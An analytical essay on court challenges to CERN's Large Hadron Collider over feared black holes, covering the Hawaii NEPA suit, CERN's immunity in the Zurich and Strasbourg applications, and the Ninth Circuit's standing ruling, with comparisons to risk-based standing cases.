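The hearing took place on 2 September, eight days before the first protons circulated in the collider. Gillmor scolded both sides for their filings. The plaintiffs had answered the government's motion to dismiss a week late, then filed a rebuttal without permission. The government had also filed an extra declaration without permission. In it Bruce Strauss, a Department of Energy official who had helped manage the American contribution, wrote that judging the LHC's safety took competence in high-energy physics, "not health physics or nuclear medicine". The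 remark was aimed at Wagner, who replied with another affidavit on the morning of the hearing. By the end of the day, Gillmor wanted no more filings without her permission, according to a government spokesman cited in *Still fussing in the courts about the LHC* (Boyle, 2008). But she refused to strike out the plaintiffs' late responses, so the missed deadline was not why the plaintiffs lost.

Gillmor immediately rejected one of the plaintiffs' claims, that the US government was bound by two European documents, one on the precautionary principle and one called the "Science and Society Action Plan". The precautionary principle holds that authorities may act against a serious possible harm before scientists have settled whether it is real. The European Union uses it to decide when governments should step in, as Tan explained on a law review's blog. The principle suited the plaintiffs' argument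 better than NEPA did, because it deals directly with what to do under scientific uncertainty. But Gillmor found that neither document had become part of American law, by treaty or otherwise.

### Nine per cent of a collider

That left NEPA. The complaint did not explain why a federal court had power to hear the case, and Gillmor remarked that the plaintiffs seemed to think filing in a federal court was enough. She identified one possible basis for jurisdiction herself. If the agencies had taken a "major federal action" without an impact statement, they would have breached a federal statute, and she could hear the suit.

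A judge considering a motion to dismiss normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. If the defendant disputes the facts on which jurisdiction depends, the judge does not, and the plaintiff has to produce evidence. At the hearing, Wagner and Sancho disputed the government's account of the American role in the collider, but they submitted nothing substantive in writing, so Gillmor relied on the government's figures.

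Earlier cases told her to look at how much of the project the federal government had paid for and how much control it had. They set no fixed threshold for either. Under a 1997 agreement with CERN, the Department of Energy had contributed $450 million to building the collider and its detectors, and the National Science Foundation had contributed $81 million. The government put the total cost of construction at $5.84 billion:

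$531 million ÷ $5,840 million ≈ 9%

Courts had found no major federal action in earlier cases where the federal share was 10%, 6% and 1.6%. Gillmor noted that other material put the collider's cost far above $5 billion, which would have made the American share smaller. That share would be under 7% at the $8 billion Tan cites.

The precedents established that a 10% federal share had once been too little to trigger a review, but not what share would have been enough. They also required the judge to compare the federal money with the cost of the whole project, so half a billion dollars was not enough just because it was a large sum. The same contribution to a cheaper and less powerful machine could have triggered a review. This test is a poor way to decide which projects need a safety study, because the American share of the bill has no bearing on how dangerous the collider is. It makes more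 sense if NEPA is meant to improve federal agencies' decisions, since an agency that pays a small part of the cost and decides nothing has little use for a study.

The evidence about control was more persuasive. The United States had agreed to help build 38 of the collider's roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets, about 2%, and to take part in building two of its four detectors. By 2008 those parts were finished and in CERN's possession. American officials could attend CERN Council meetings and receive its documents, but they had no vote and no part in financial, policy or management decisions. Gillmor compared this with earlier cases in which federal officials had only sat on a technical advisory panel, or could not meaningfully influence the building of a logging road. In those cases, too, the courts had found no major federal action.

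Gillmor saw no reason to treat the collider differently because it was an international project. A federal court in California had looked at the same two factors in a 2007 case about American financing for oil, coal and gas projects abroad. She observed that nobody had suggested a policy reason for another approach. A lawyer for the plaintiffs might have tried to offer one, perhaps by arguing that the feared harm would reach the United States, unlike most effects of a foreign project.

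Gillmor's treatment of the running costs is easier to criticise. The National Science Foundation planned to spend another $87 million on operating and maintaining the detectors. The Department of Energy had budgeted about $63 million for the 2008 fiscal year and $72 million for 2009. These sums total about $222 million, more than two-fifths of the construction money. Gillmor excluded all of it because, under an earlier ruling, money budgeted but not yet paid does not count. But the 2008 fiscal year had only four days left when she signed the order, and the department had presumably already spent much of that year's money.

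Leaving out the running costs also weakened the plaintiffs' case, because they feared the collider's operation, not its construction. They had sued too early for the operating money to count. The construction money did count, but the agencies had already spent it, and NEPA does not require a statement for a completed action. The government argued separately that any duty had arisen when it committed itself to the project in 1997 or 1998, so the plaintiffs had sued too late.

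Even if Gillmor had counted the running costs, the plaintiffs would probably have lost. She did not know what share of the operating budget the American money would cover, and paying for detectors and researchers gave the United States no control over the beams. Legal Planet considered her ruling consistent with the law in her part of the country, though it said that it is generally unclear when a partly federal project falls under NEPA. Gillmor found no major federal action, so she dismissed the case for lack of subject-matter jurisdiction and did not decide the government's other arguments, including standing.

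### The last page of the order

Gillmor also discussed the dispute itself, though her ruling did not depend on it. She wrote that the suit reflected "disagreement among scientists" about what the collider might do, and that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". But she said Congress had not enacted NEPA to have that debate in federal court. She quoted the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Metropolitan Edison*: "The political process, and not NEPA, provides the appropriate forum" for policy disagreements.

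Johnson admired how the judge handled the case and noted that she did not disparage the plaintiffs' claim. But her remark about disagreement was not a finding that the danger was an open scientific question. She had just ruled that she had no power to hear the case, and no expert had testified before her about black holes. She also did not say how many scientists were on each side.

The quotation from *Metropolitan Edison* fits the collider case less well than it seems. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, people living nearby wanted regulators to study the psychological harm that restarting the undamaged reactor would cause. The Supreme Court held that NEPA did not require this because the statute concerns changes to the physical environment, not the fear of an accident. Wagner and Sancho complained of a physical change, the destruction of the Earth. Whether a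 collider could cause it is also a question of fact, whereas the quoted sentence was about policy.

It is also hard to see which political process could have helped the plaintiffs. Gillmor had found that the United States had minimal control over the collider. Americans could ask Congress to withhold future money, but the 20 governments with votes on the CERN Council were all European. Cartlidge reports that Johnson thought courts must step in if that is what it takes to halt such an experiment. That is a reasonable answer to Gillmor's closing passage, but it does not give her jurisdiction. NEPA gave her power over what federal agencies did, and she had found that they were not running the collider.

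### Other routes to a judge

Gilles Cuniberti, writing for a website about cross-border disputes, found the order disappointing. Gillmor had decided only that a federal court lacked power to hear the claim, which left open whether an American state court could. She also had not discussed two other grounds for federal jurisdiction. One covers certain cases in which the United States is a party, and the other, diversity jurisdiction, covers disputes between citizens of different states or between Americans and foreigners.

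As Cuniberti acknowledged, the plaintiffs had the burden of raising those grounds and did not do so. Probably neither would have saved their case. Even if suing federal agencies had been enough to get them into court, they would still have needed to name a law that the agencies had broken, and NEPA was the only American one they had. Diversity jurisdiction does not cover suits against federal agencies, which are not citizens of any state, and courts generally refuse it when there are foreigners on both sides, as there were here with Sancho and CERN. The state courts were more promising, but only for a suit against CERN itself.

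Johnson wrote in 2009 that because CERN had no immunity in American courts, the main problem for a plaintiff suing CERN there would be personal jurisdiction. He suggested that Hawaii's courts might have jurisdiction simply because a disaster would obliterate Hawaii, and thought there were strong arguments for this. But he considered Illinois much safer. Its courts can claim jurisdiction as far as the US Constitution allows, which means over any defendant that has deliberately carried on activities in the state and can fairly be sued there.

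In 1999 CERN realised that it could not afford enough computers to handle the collider's data, about 15 million gigabytes a year, so it set up a network of computing centres around the world. American centres were to take a quarter of the data at the full rate, and Fermilab, near Chicago, was to take half of that. Fermilab also helped to keep the network running around the clock, and CERN had a computing arrangement with the University of Chicago. Johnson pointed to a Virginia case in which using a computer network in the state had been enough to establish jurisdiction, and called jurisdiction in Illinois "clear-cut".

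That seems too confident. When a defendant is not based in a state, its activities there usually have to be connected with the claim against it. The Illinois computers would analyse collisions after they had happened in Geneva. Johnson could reply that CERN would have no reason to run the collider if nobody could analyse the data, which is a real but indirect connection. The alternative, suing CERN in Illinois over its activities elsewhere, has become harder since the Supreme Court held in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014) that a company can face such suits only in places where it is essentially at home. Illinois is clearly not CERN's home.

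A plaintiff in Illinois would also have had to deliver the papers through the Swiss foreign ministry, which would have been slow but possible. Enforcement would have been harder. If CERN had ignored an injunction, an Illinois judge could have acted only against people and property within reach of American courts. In practice, that would have meant cutting off American help, which was Wagner's plan from the start. According to Boyle, Strauss had already said that the Hawaii suit could not affect the collider's operations because the federal role in building it had ended.

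### A NEPA claim today

The same claim would now be harder to make at nearly every step. Congress amended NEPA in June 2023, and the statute itself now defines a major federal action as one that the agency determines is subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. The definition excludes non-federal projects with minimal federal funding, as well as those with minimal federal involvement where the agency cannot control the outcome. Gillmor weighed funding and control together, but a project can now fall outside NEPA on either ground. The definition also excludes activities whose effects lie entirely outside the United States, but that exclusion would not apply here because the feared black hole would swallow the whole Earth.

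The regulation on unlikely catastrophes no longer exists. The stricter original, from 1978, required an agency that went ahead despite important gaps in its knowledge to include a "worst case analysis" and say how probable the worst case was. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986), the White House office that wrote the NEPA regulations, replaced this with the version in force in 2008, which required credible scientific evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incomplete or unavailable information* still had almost the same wording in January 2025, as section 1502.21(d).

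That month President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had directed the Council on Environmental Quality to write the regulations. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then abolished them all from 11 April 2025, on the grounds that the Council might lack authority to bind other agencies without the order. A second rule with the same title made the removal final on 8 January 2026. Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, according to JD Supra's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*, and the Department of Energy issued its own on 30 June 2025.

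The change would make no difference to a suit like Wagner's, which failed before the regulation could apply. It would matter more in a suit over an accelerator that the Department of Energy built and ran itself. An opponent of such a machine could once cite a government-wide rule that "reasonably foreseeable" effects included improbable catastrophes. The statute still refers to reasonably foreseeable effects, but unless the department's own procedures say that these include a remote chance of disaster, the opponent would now have to persuade a judge that they do.

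The Supreme Court has also made it harder to challenge a study that an agency has completed. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, concerned a planned crude-oil railway in Utah. The Court held that regulators did not have to study the effects of extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage elsewhere. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, the Court told lower courts to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions. If the Department of Energy had written an impact statement for the collider that relied on CERN's safety report and dismissed Rainer Plaga's objections in a paragraph, a judge in 2008 might have asked whether a paragraph was enough, but a judge today would very probably accept it.

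## 2008: the Zurich and Strasbourg applications

European critics of the collider went to court in the summer of 2008. Schröter, who later brought the main German case, sued CERN in Zurich's district court, and a group from three countries complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

### What CERN's immunity covers

CERN has a separate treaty with each of its host countries, Switzerland and France. The Swiss treaty, the Swiss Federal Council's *Abkommen zwischen dem Schweizerischen Bundesrat und der Europäischen Organisation für Kernphysikalische Forschung* (1955), exempts CERN and its property from the jurisdiction of every court unless the CERN Council, or someone it has authorised, expressly waives the exemption. Swiss officials may not enter the site without the director-general's consent, and CERN's archives and documents are inviolable. Even a judge willing to hear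 a case could not have sent an inspector into the tunnel or made CERN hand over its internal safety papers. The 1965 French treaty gives similar protection.

CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) extended the immunity to CERN's other member states. Germany and Austria were among the first twelve countries to ratify it. The protocol makes a few exceptions, including one for accidents involving CERN's motor vehicles, but none allows an Austrian to sue CERN in Austria over fears that it will create a black hole.

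CERN's legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, told CERN's own bulletin that the organization needs immunity because a single country could otherwise refuse work permits to its staff or tax the money that other members pay in. She denied that CERN operates in a "legal vacuum", pointing out that it has to settle its disputes by other means. Staff can go to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and contractors can go to arbitration, where independent experts chosen by the two sides decide the dispute. Neither route is open to a member of the public who thinks an experiment is dangerous.

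The treaties give such a person some recourse, but the terms differ. The Swiss agreement requires CERN to take suitable steps towards a satisfactory settlement of private-law disputes. The 2004 protocol lets CERN choose how to resolve disputes over damage, as long as the method is timely, fair, impartial and binding. The French treaty is the most specific, since by Johnson's account it requires CERN to submit non-contractual disputes to arbitration.

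### The Zurich action

The Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, had already applied the immunity strictly in a case about the tunnel that now houses the LHC. Five companies had contracted in 1983 to build the tunnel for an earlier collider, and later claimed an extra 430 million Swiss francs. Arbitrators awarded them 45 million. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992), the companies asked the tribunal to annul the award, but it refused to hear the case. Many countries let people sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings, but the tribunal held that this exception does not apply to international organisations. It described CERN's duty to provide another way of settling disputes as the counterpart of its immunity.

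This left the Zurich court very little discretion. Johnson reports that the court dismissed the action because of the treaty, and he cites a document from the case dated 3 June 2008 and headed "Klage betreffend Gefährdung meines Lebens" (action concerning the endangerment of my life).

As far as Johnson could tell in 2009, none of the collider's opponents had asked CERN for arbitration. He thought arbitration might be pointless, since CERN would control its form. But a request would have taken little effort, and a refusal would have been useful evidence in the Strasbourg court, which had already considered what happens when immunity leaves someone with no way to pursue a claim.

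That case was *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, decided in 1999. Two men had worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt through outside firms. When their work there ended, they asked the German labour courts to declare them employees of the agency. The agency claimed immunity and the German courts accepted it. The men then complained that Germany had denied them access to a court, in breach of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg court held that a state may grant immunity to an international organisation if the resulting restriction on access to a court is proportionate, and that an important factor is whether the claimants have "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. It thought these two did, because the agency had an appeals board and they could also seek damages from the firms, and it concluded that Germany had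 not violated the Convention.

The tunnel builders would have failed this test, because they had already been through an arbitration. Schröter's position was stronger, because the Swiss treaty promised a suitable procedure but there was no standing body to hear such a complaint. Euan MacDonald (2009), in *GAL - and The End Of The World As We Know It*, a post on a blog about global administrative law, wrote that CERN's safety reports were arguably not the fair and impartial settlement that the 2004 protocol requires. He also suggested that CERN would be better protected if an independent international body reviewed its safety work, since national courts would then have very little reason to override its immunity.

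I would still not have expected Schröter to win.

MacDonald knew of no decision that had set immunity aside for anyone outside an organisation's own staff. In 2013, in a case that relatives of the Srebrenica dead brought over the United Nations' immunity, the Strasbourg court added that the lack of an alternative remedy does not by itself make immunity unlawful. Article 6 also covers only disputes about a person's civil rights. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station lost because they had not shown that it exposed them to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. Schröter would have faced the same circular requirement to show the danger before getting a hearing on whether it existed.

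### The complaint to Strasbourg

The Strasbourg applicants filed their complaint on 26 August 2008, according to the blogging site Science 2.0, which described them as physicists, professors and students, mostly from Germany and Austria. Adrian Hollaender, whom the site called a professor of international law, drafted the legal arguments. The three main signatories came from Switzerland, Germany and Austria, and Markus Goritschnig spoke for the group, which called itself LHC-Kritik. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* named Otto Rössler as one of the opponents behind the complaint, but Science 2.0 reported that he was not involved in the case, although his theories featured prominently in it.

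The Strasbourg court can hear complaints only against states that have joined the Convention. All 20 of CERN's member states had joined, but CERN itself had not, so the court could not hear a suit against CERN, which is how press reports often described the case. Science 2.0 wrote that the complaint was directed at all 20 states, but the court's file, no. 41028/08, was titled *Goritschnig v. Austria*.

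The main argument rested on Article 2, the right to life, which requires states to protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court held Turkey responsible after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. Experts had warned about the gas two years earlier, and the authorities had done too little. The collider's critics could likewise say that governments had received a warning and failed to act. But the danger of methane was undisputed, while governments had a detailed report from CERN that rejected the warnings about the collider. The critics also complained, according to Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine*, that CERN's risk analysis did not follow standard rules.

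Two admissibility rules also stood in the way. The first is that an applicant must be a victim of a violation. A reader who commented on Cuniberti's post about the collider suits noted that it might be too late by the time anyone qualified. The rule does allow complaints about future violations, but in 1995 the body that then screened Strasbourg applications rejected a complaint by Polynesians about French nuclear tests. It required "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation would affect the applicant personally, and said that suspicion or conjecture was not enough.

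Applicants must also try their own country's courts first. MacDonald understood the group to be arguing that this was pointless, because an earlier contract case had shown that national courts would uphold CERN's immunity. This argument explains why the group did not sue CERN at home, but not why they did not sue their own governments, which CERN's immunity does not protect. Schröter's German case showed that such a suit was possible.

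### Three days to a refusal

The applicants asked for interim measures that would keep the collider shut down until the court ruled. According to Science 2.0, they did not ask the court to limit it to 2 TeV instead, about the energy of the largest American collider.

The court orders interim measures only in exceptional cases, when an applicant faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm. Most of its orders bar a state from deporting someone who might be tortured or killed on arrival. Since a 2005 judgment, the court has treated interim measures as binding on the state concerned. The applicant has to supply enough evidence to make the risk credible. The end of the world would be irreparable, so the difficulty for Goritschnig's group was showing that the risk was real.

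The Strasbourg court refused the request on 29 August, twelve days before the first protons went round the ring. Its short e-mail gave no reasons, which was normal for such requests at the time. The judges may have found the evidence too weak, but they may equally have thought that the applicants should have gone to their national courts first, or that Austria, with one of the twenty votes on the CERN Council, could not have stopped the machine. They had very little time to study the science. The complaint relied partly on Rainer Plaga's paper, which was less than three weeks old, and Giddings and Mangano's reply appeared at about the time of the refusal.

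The complaint itself was still pending. Science 2.0 reported that Goritschnig called the decision "not a negative sign as such" and that a court spokeswoman expected the proceedings to take several years. No record of how they ended has come to light. The court most likely declared the application inadmissible without publishing a decision. Its online database leaves out decisions by single judges, who deal with clearly inadmissible cases, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Reports of Judgments and Decisions*. Very few applications get further. In 2025, the court dealt with 234 applications concerning Austria and rejected or struck out 229 of them, according to its *Austria* (2026).

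### The planned complaint to the United Nations

In October 2009, as CERN prepared to restart the collider, Goritschnig's group announced another complaint, this time to the United Nations in Geneva. According to the announcement, reproduced in the blog post *Collider blues* (2009), the complaint would demand a risk evaluation by people outside CERN and focus on Switzerland and France, because the collider is on their territory. No filing or ruling has come to light.

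The announcement did not name a UN body. The obvious candidate was the Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints from individuals under a treaty, the First Optional Protocol. The Committee could not have heard a complaint against Switzerland, which has never joined the protocol. France has joined, but with a reservation that excludes matters already before another international body, and this might have applied because of the Strasbourg application.

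The Committee had also rejected a similar complaint in 1996, from two residents of French Polynesia, Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, who feared that French nuclear tests would crack the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident. The Committee noted that scientists disagreed sharply about this and said that it could not determine who was right. It therefore treated scientific disagreement as a reason not to proceed, and a complaint about black holes would have failed for the same reason.

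### What the climate judgment would change

The Strasbourg court considered another large, shared risk in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*. An association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes older people to dangerous heat. The court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges ruled on 9 April 2024 (KlimaSeniorinnen, 2024).

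The court ruled that the four women could not bring the complaint themselves. It feared that almost anyone could claim to be a victim of climate change, so it required individuals to show high-intensity exposure to its effects and a pressing need for protection. But it let the association proceed without asking whether any member met that standard. An association qualifies if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people against climate harm and can genuinely represent them.

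The association then won. The court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, and did not decide whether it had also violated the right to life. According to Global 2000, an Austrian environmental group, Switzerland's failings included not setting a carbon budget or otherwise quantifying its limits on emissions, and missing its earlier targets.

LHC-Kritik, or a more formal successor, could use this rule to argue that a danger to everyone also calls for a representative, since no individual is more exposed to a black hole than anyone else. But the court justified the special rule by the particular features of climate change and did not extend it to every group worried about a global threat. On the same day, in *Duarte Agostinho*, it also refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. An Austrian would therefore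 have great difficulty suing Switzerland over the collider, and the Swiss signatory would be a much better applicant.

The evidence would be a bigger problem. In the climate case, the court relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings Switzerland did not contest, and did not settle a scientific dispute. Passages quoted by Greenpeace (2024) also cite the wide recognition that states had done too little and governments' own acknowledgement of the threat. A court that relied on the same kinds of evidence would reject the claim about black holes, because the scientific consensus and governments' own statements both indicated that the collider was safe.

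A Swiss applicant might do better with a complaint about procedure. The 1955 agreement leaves Switzerland free to take precautions for its own security, although it must consult CERN about them as soon as circumstances allow. This power extends to technical safety. *Protection against ionising radiation and the Safety of the Facilities*, a later agreement between France, Switzerland and CERN, cites it as part of its legal basis. An applicant could argue that Switzerland should have used the power to commission an independent review before the collider started. Under the 1955 agreement, Switzerland bears no international responsibility for what CERN does, but that would be a weak defence to a complaint about Switzerland's own failure to act. The applicant would still have to persuade the court that the warnings were credible enough to require such a review.

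## 2010: the US appeal and the rule against speculative injury

Walter Wagner appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Hawaii. Three judges heard the case in Honolulu on 17 June 2010, when the collider had been running at half its design energy for eleven weeks. On 24 August they upheld the dismissal in a three-page memorandum that does not count as a precedent. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (PhysOrg.com, 2010) reported that Wagner planned to ask for a review, but the dismissal stood.

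Judge Gillmor had ruled that the American role was too small to be a major federal action. The appeals court upheld her ruling for a different reason, that Wagner lacked standing, a question she had not decided. An appeals court can uphold a ruling for any reason the record supports. The judges didn't explain why they didn't use hers. They may have doubted that it was really about jurisdiction, since asking whether an agency's action is "major" comes close to asking whether the agency broke the law.

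### How Wagner failed the test

The three-part test for standing comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a Supreme Court decision of 1992. Wagner failed every part.

The first part is injury. Wagner complained that the agencies had skipped a procedure, but he still had to show that he himself faced a "credible threat of harm". The judges took that phrase from a 2002 case about California farmers who feared that federal water releases would leave their irrigation water too salty. The court had let the farmers sue before any crops were damaged. The judges wrote that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm does not count as an injury.

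On causation, the judges noted that CERN had proposed and built the collider and that the United States, only an observer on CERN's Council, did not control it. Any destruction of the Earth would therefore be "in no way attributable" to the missing American impact statement. On remedy, they settled a point Gillmor had left open, finding that CERN was not a party because nobody had properly served it with the court papers. An order against the American agencies would not affect the collider.

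Either of these last two holdings alone would have ended the case. *Lujan* involved similar facts. Environmental groups had sued over American support for foreign projects, including a development scheme in Sri Lanka, that threatened rare animals. Four justices pointed out that a US agency was paying less than 10% of the Sri Lankan scheme's costs, and that nothing suggested the scheme would stop without the money. Wagner's position was weaker because the United States had already paid its share of the collider's construction and the collider was running.

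Wagner's best reply would have been that the test is looser for procedural rights. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about greenhouse gases, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a plaintiff with such a right needs only "some possibility" that a court order will make whoever is causing the injury reconsider. An American study that found a real danger could conceivably have made CERN reconsider, and the Ninth Circuit judges did not discuss this. But the usual example of the looser rule, also from *Lujan*, is a person living next to the site of a planned dam that needs a federal licence. The agency that studies the dam can refuse the licence, whereas CERN did not need an American agency's permission to run the collider. So the judges were probably right about causation and remedy.

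### Did the judges rule on the physics?

The holding on injury is harder to assess because the judges gave it only a few sentences. They may have judged the science and found Wagner's fear not credible without saying so. They had material for such a judgment, since the government had put CERN's 2008 safety review into the record. The physicists who supported the government in Hawaii also filed another brief on appeal, partly to correct what they saw as Wagner's misuse of their first one. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which filed the brief for them, summarises it in *But the World Might Explode*. The physicists asked the court whether plaintiffs have standing when their claim is "only a hypothesis that is contradicted by all credible scientific evidence". A judge who accepted that description would have decided the scientific question without hearing a witness.

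The other reading is that Wagner had offered only a possibility. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, he alleged in his complaint that the collisions could destroy the Earth and acknowledged that there were competing theories. A plaintiff has to prove standing, and the appeals judges mentioned no evidence from him of how likely a disaster was. On this reading, they did not need to decide whether black holes evaporate, and they would have treated a suit over a dam the same way if the plaintiff had shown only that dams can leak.

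The second reading fits the judges' wording better, since they criticised what Wagner had alleged and did not mention CERN's review or the physicists' brief. But Gillmor had written of "disagreement among scientists", and if that was a fair description, the judges should have explained why a danger that scientists disagreed about was not a credible threat. The case they cited on speculative fear does not help much. Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom the FBI had wrongly arrested over the 2004 Madrid train bombings, lost that case mainly because a settlement had already given him most of what a ruling could.

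The rule is also circular, because Wagner had to show the danger before he could ask for a study of it. Schröter would have met the same problem in Strasbourg. When courts assess standing, they assume that the plaintiff will win on the merits. That assumption could not supply the missing evidence of danger, because winning a NEPA case would have established only that the agencies owed the public a study.

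### How small a risk is enough

Wagner might have done better if he had quantified the risk. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies, has accepted some very small risks as grounds to sue. The best example is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had exempted some uses from an international ban. An environmental group with nearly half a million members sued, and its expert expected the exemption to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

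The court at first dismissed the case because each member's yearly risk was trivial. It reversed itself after the EPA's expert said that a lifetime figure made more sense. The pesticide industry estimated that the rule gave a person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer, and the EPA estimated 1 in 129,000. The court held that this risk was enough for standing, because two to four of the group's members would be expected to get cancer. It expressed no opinion on whether courts should use such numbers, and the group lost on the merits.

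A year later the same court became much stricter. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007) concerned dashboard warnings for underinflated tyres. A consumer group argued that a weak safety standard would leave several hundred more people injured each year, some of them its members. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that almost any regulation slightly raises or lowers somebody's risk, so a loose rule on who may sue would let almost anyone challenge almost any regulation. He required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial risk overall. He also refused to add up the small risks of 130,000 members, which is hard to reconcile with the court's earlier reasoning about two to four cancers. The court dismissed the case in 2008. The lawyers Sturkie and Logan (2011) compared four of the court's rulings from this period and found that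 its approach varied with the kind of case.

The Supreme Court also rejected a statistical argument for standing in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). It held that an organisation must identify a member who will be harmed and cannot rely on the odds that one of its hundreds of thousands of members will be. Mank (2011) had earlier read the decision as rejecting standing based on probability, but came to a somewhat different view of what it meant for the 2006 cancer ruling. *Summers* would not have directly hurt Wagner's case, since he was suing over a risk to himself.

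*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* would have made his case harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court (2013) held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that the injury they feared depended on a chain of five uncertain events. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and in 2014 it confirmed that either was enough.

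The black-hole scenario also depends on a chain of conditions. The conditions in *Clapper* were mostly decisions by officials and judges, which the Court was reluctant to guess at, while those in the collider case are facts of physics, which an expert can at least testify about. But a plaintiff would still need evidence for every condition, because the disaster can't happen if any one of them is impossible.

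In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors challenged looser rules on an abortion drug that they did not prescribe. Kavanaugh, by then a justice, wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that an injury must have happened already or be "likely to occur soon". Under that test, even if a black-hole disaster at the collider were certain, Giddings and Mangano's shortest timescale of 300,000 years would put it far too late to injure anyone now alive. A plaintiff would have to rely on a faster scenario, such as a strangelet or Otto Rössler's five-year estimate, or on the looser timing rule for procedural rights.

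### The 2006 figure applied to a collider

Suppose a court accepted 1 in 200,000 as enough. If the world ends, everyone dies, so each person's risk of dying is the same as the probability of the disaster:

1 ÷ 200,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

A plaintiff would therefore need evidence that the collider had at least a 1 in 200,000 chance of destroying the Earth over its lifetime. Over a 20-year run, that is about 1 in 4 million per year. CERN's 2008 reviewers did not publish an overall probability, so the closest comparison is with the older bounds on strangelet risk at RHIC.

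| Figure | Probability | Compared with 1 in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds that Brookhaven's reviewers first described as comfortable | About 1 in 10,000 | 20 times higher |
| Weakest of the Moon bounds | 1 in 100,000 | Twice as high |
| Supernova bound of Dar and colleagues, over ten years | 1 in 50 million | 250 times lower |

The first two rows give only upper limits on the risk, so they help the plaintiff less than they seem to. The cancer figures were estimates of what would actually happen, from a model that both sides used. To match the 2006 case, Wagner would have needed an expert to estimate the probability itself and defend the estimate, but no accepted theory provided a basis for such an estimate.

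In a footnote to *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show for standing. Death is worse than a nonfatal cancer, so the threshold should be lower than 1 in 200,000, though no court has said by how much. The number of victims does not lower the threshold further, because standing depends on the plaintiff's own risk. A 1 in 200,000 chance of destroying the world amounts to 30,000 expected deaths, using Adrian Kent's population figure of 6 billion. The methyl bromide rule gave each person a similar risk of a lesser harm, and its expected toll was perhaps a dozen deaths.

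The two risks also differ in how they add up across a group. If half a million people each have an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of cancer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is about 92%. If they instead share a single 1 in 200,000 chance of the world ending, the chance that any of them is harmed is still only 1 in 200,000. The D.C. Circuit could therefore be fairly confident in 2006 that the rule would give some of the group's members cancer, but a court could not be as confident that a collider would harm any of the plaintiffs, however many people joined the suit.

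### Harm that everyone shares

Everybody on Earth could have shared Wagner's fear, and some judges would have rejected his suit for that reason alone. Judge David Sentelle, who sat on the tyre case, doubted that a group could sue over an increased risk no different from the general public's. When *Massachusetts v. EPA* was before the D.C. Circuit, he had similarly written that global warming was harmful to "humanity at large" and not to the plaintiffs in particular.

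The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a concrete harm can support standing even if it is "widely shared", and that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". In his opinion in the tyre case, Kavanaugh explained why the number of people affected does not by itself defeat standing. A shared grievance fails when it is abstract, such as a wish that the government would obey the law, but when a disaster hurts thousands of people, each of them has an injury of their own. By that reasoning, a black hole that destroyed the Earth would injure each person individually, even though it killed everyone.

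*Massachusetts v. EPA* would still have helped Wagner less than its language suggests. The Court gave Massachusetts special treatment because it was a state. The sea had already begun to cover its coast, and the EPA did not dispute that greenhouse gases cause warming. The effect of reducing the American share also matters more than the size of that share. American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and the Court considered that enough because cutting part of the emissions removes part of the harm. The United States had paid about 9% of the cost of building the collider, but withdrawing later support would not have reduced the risk from the collisions proportionally.

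A rule this strict may leave nobody able to sue over a danger whose probability can't be estimated. In 2007 the Court quoted its earlier warning that if widespread injury defeated standing, the most harmful government actions "could be questioned by nobody". In 2024 it held that the lack of any other possible plaintiff does not justify finding standing, since some issues belong to the political process. The two statements are compatible, because whether everyone shares a harm does not settle who has standing. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) observes that American law lets agencies decide whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable. An outsider who wants a federal judge to check that decision must first produce evidence of the risk, and the agency running the experiment may be the only body with the money and expertise to study it. State courts set their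 own rules on standing, and some, including California's, are more generous.

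## 2008 to 2012: the German courts and the test for apocalyptic harm

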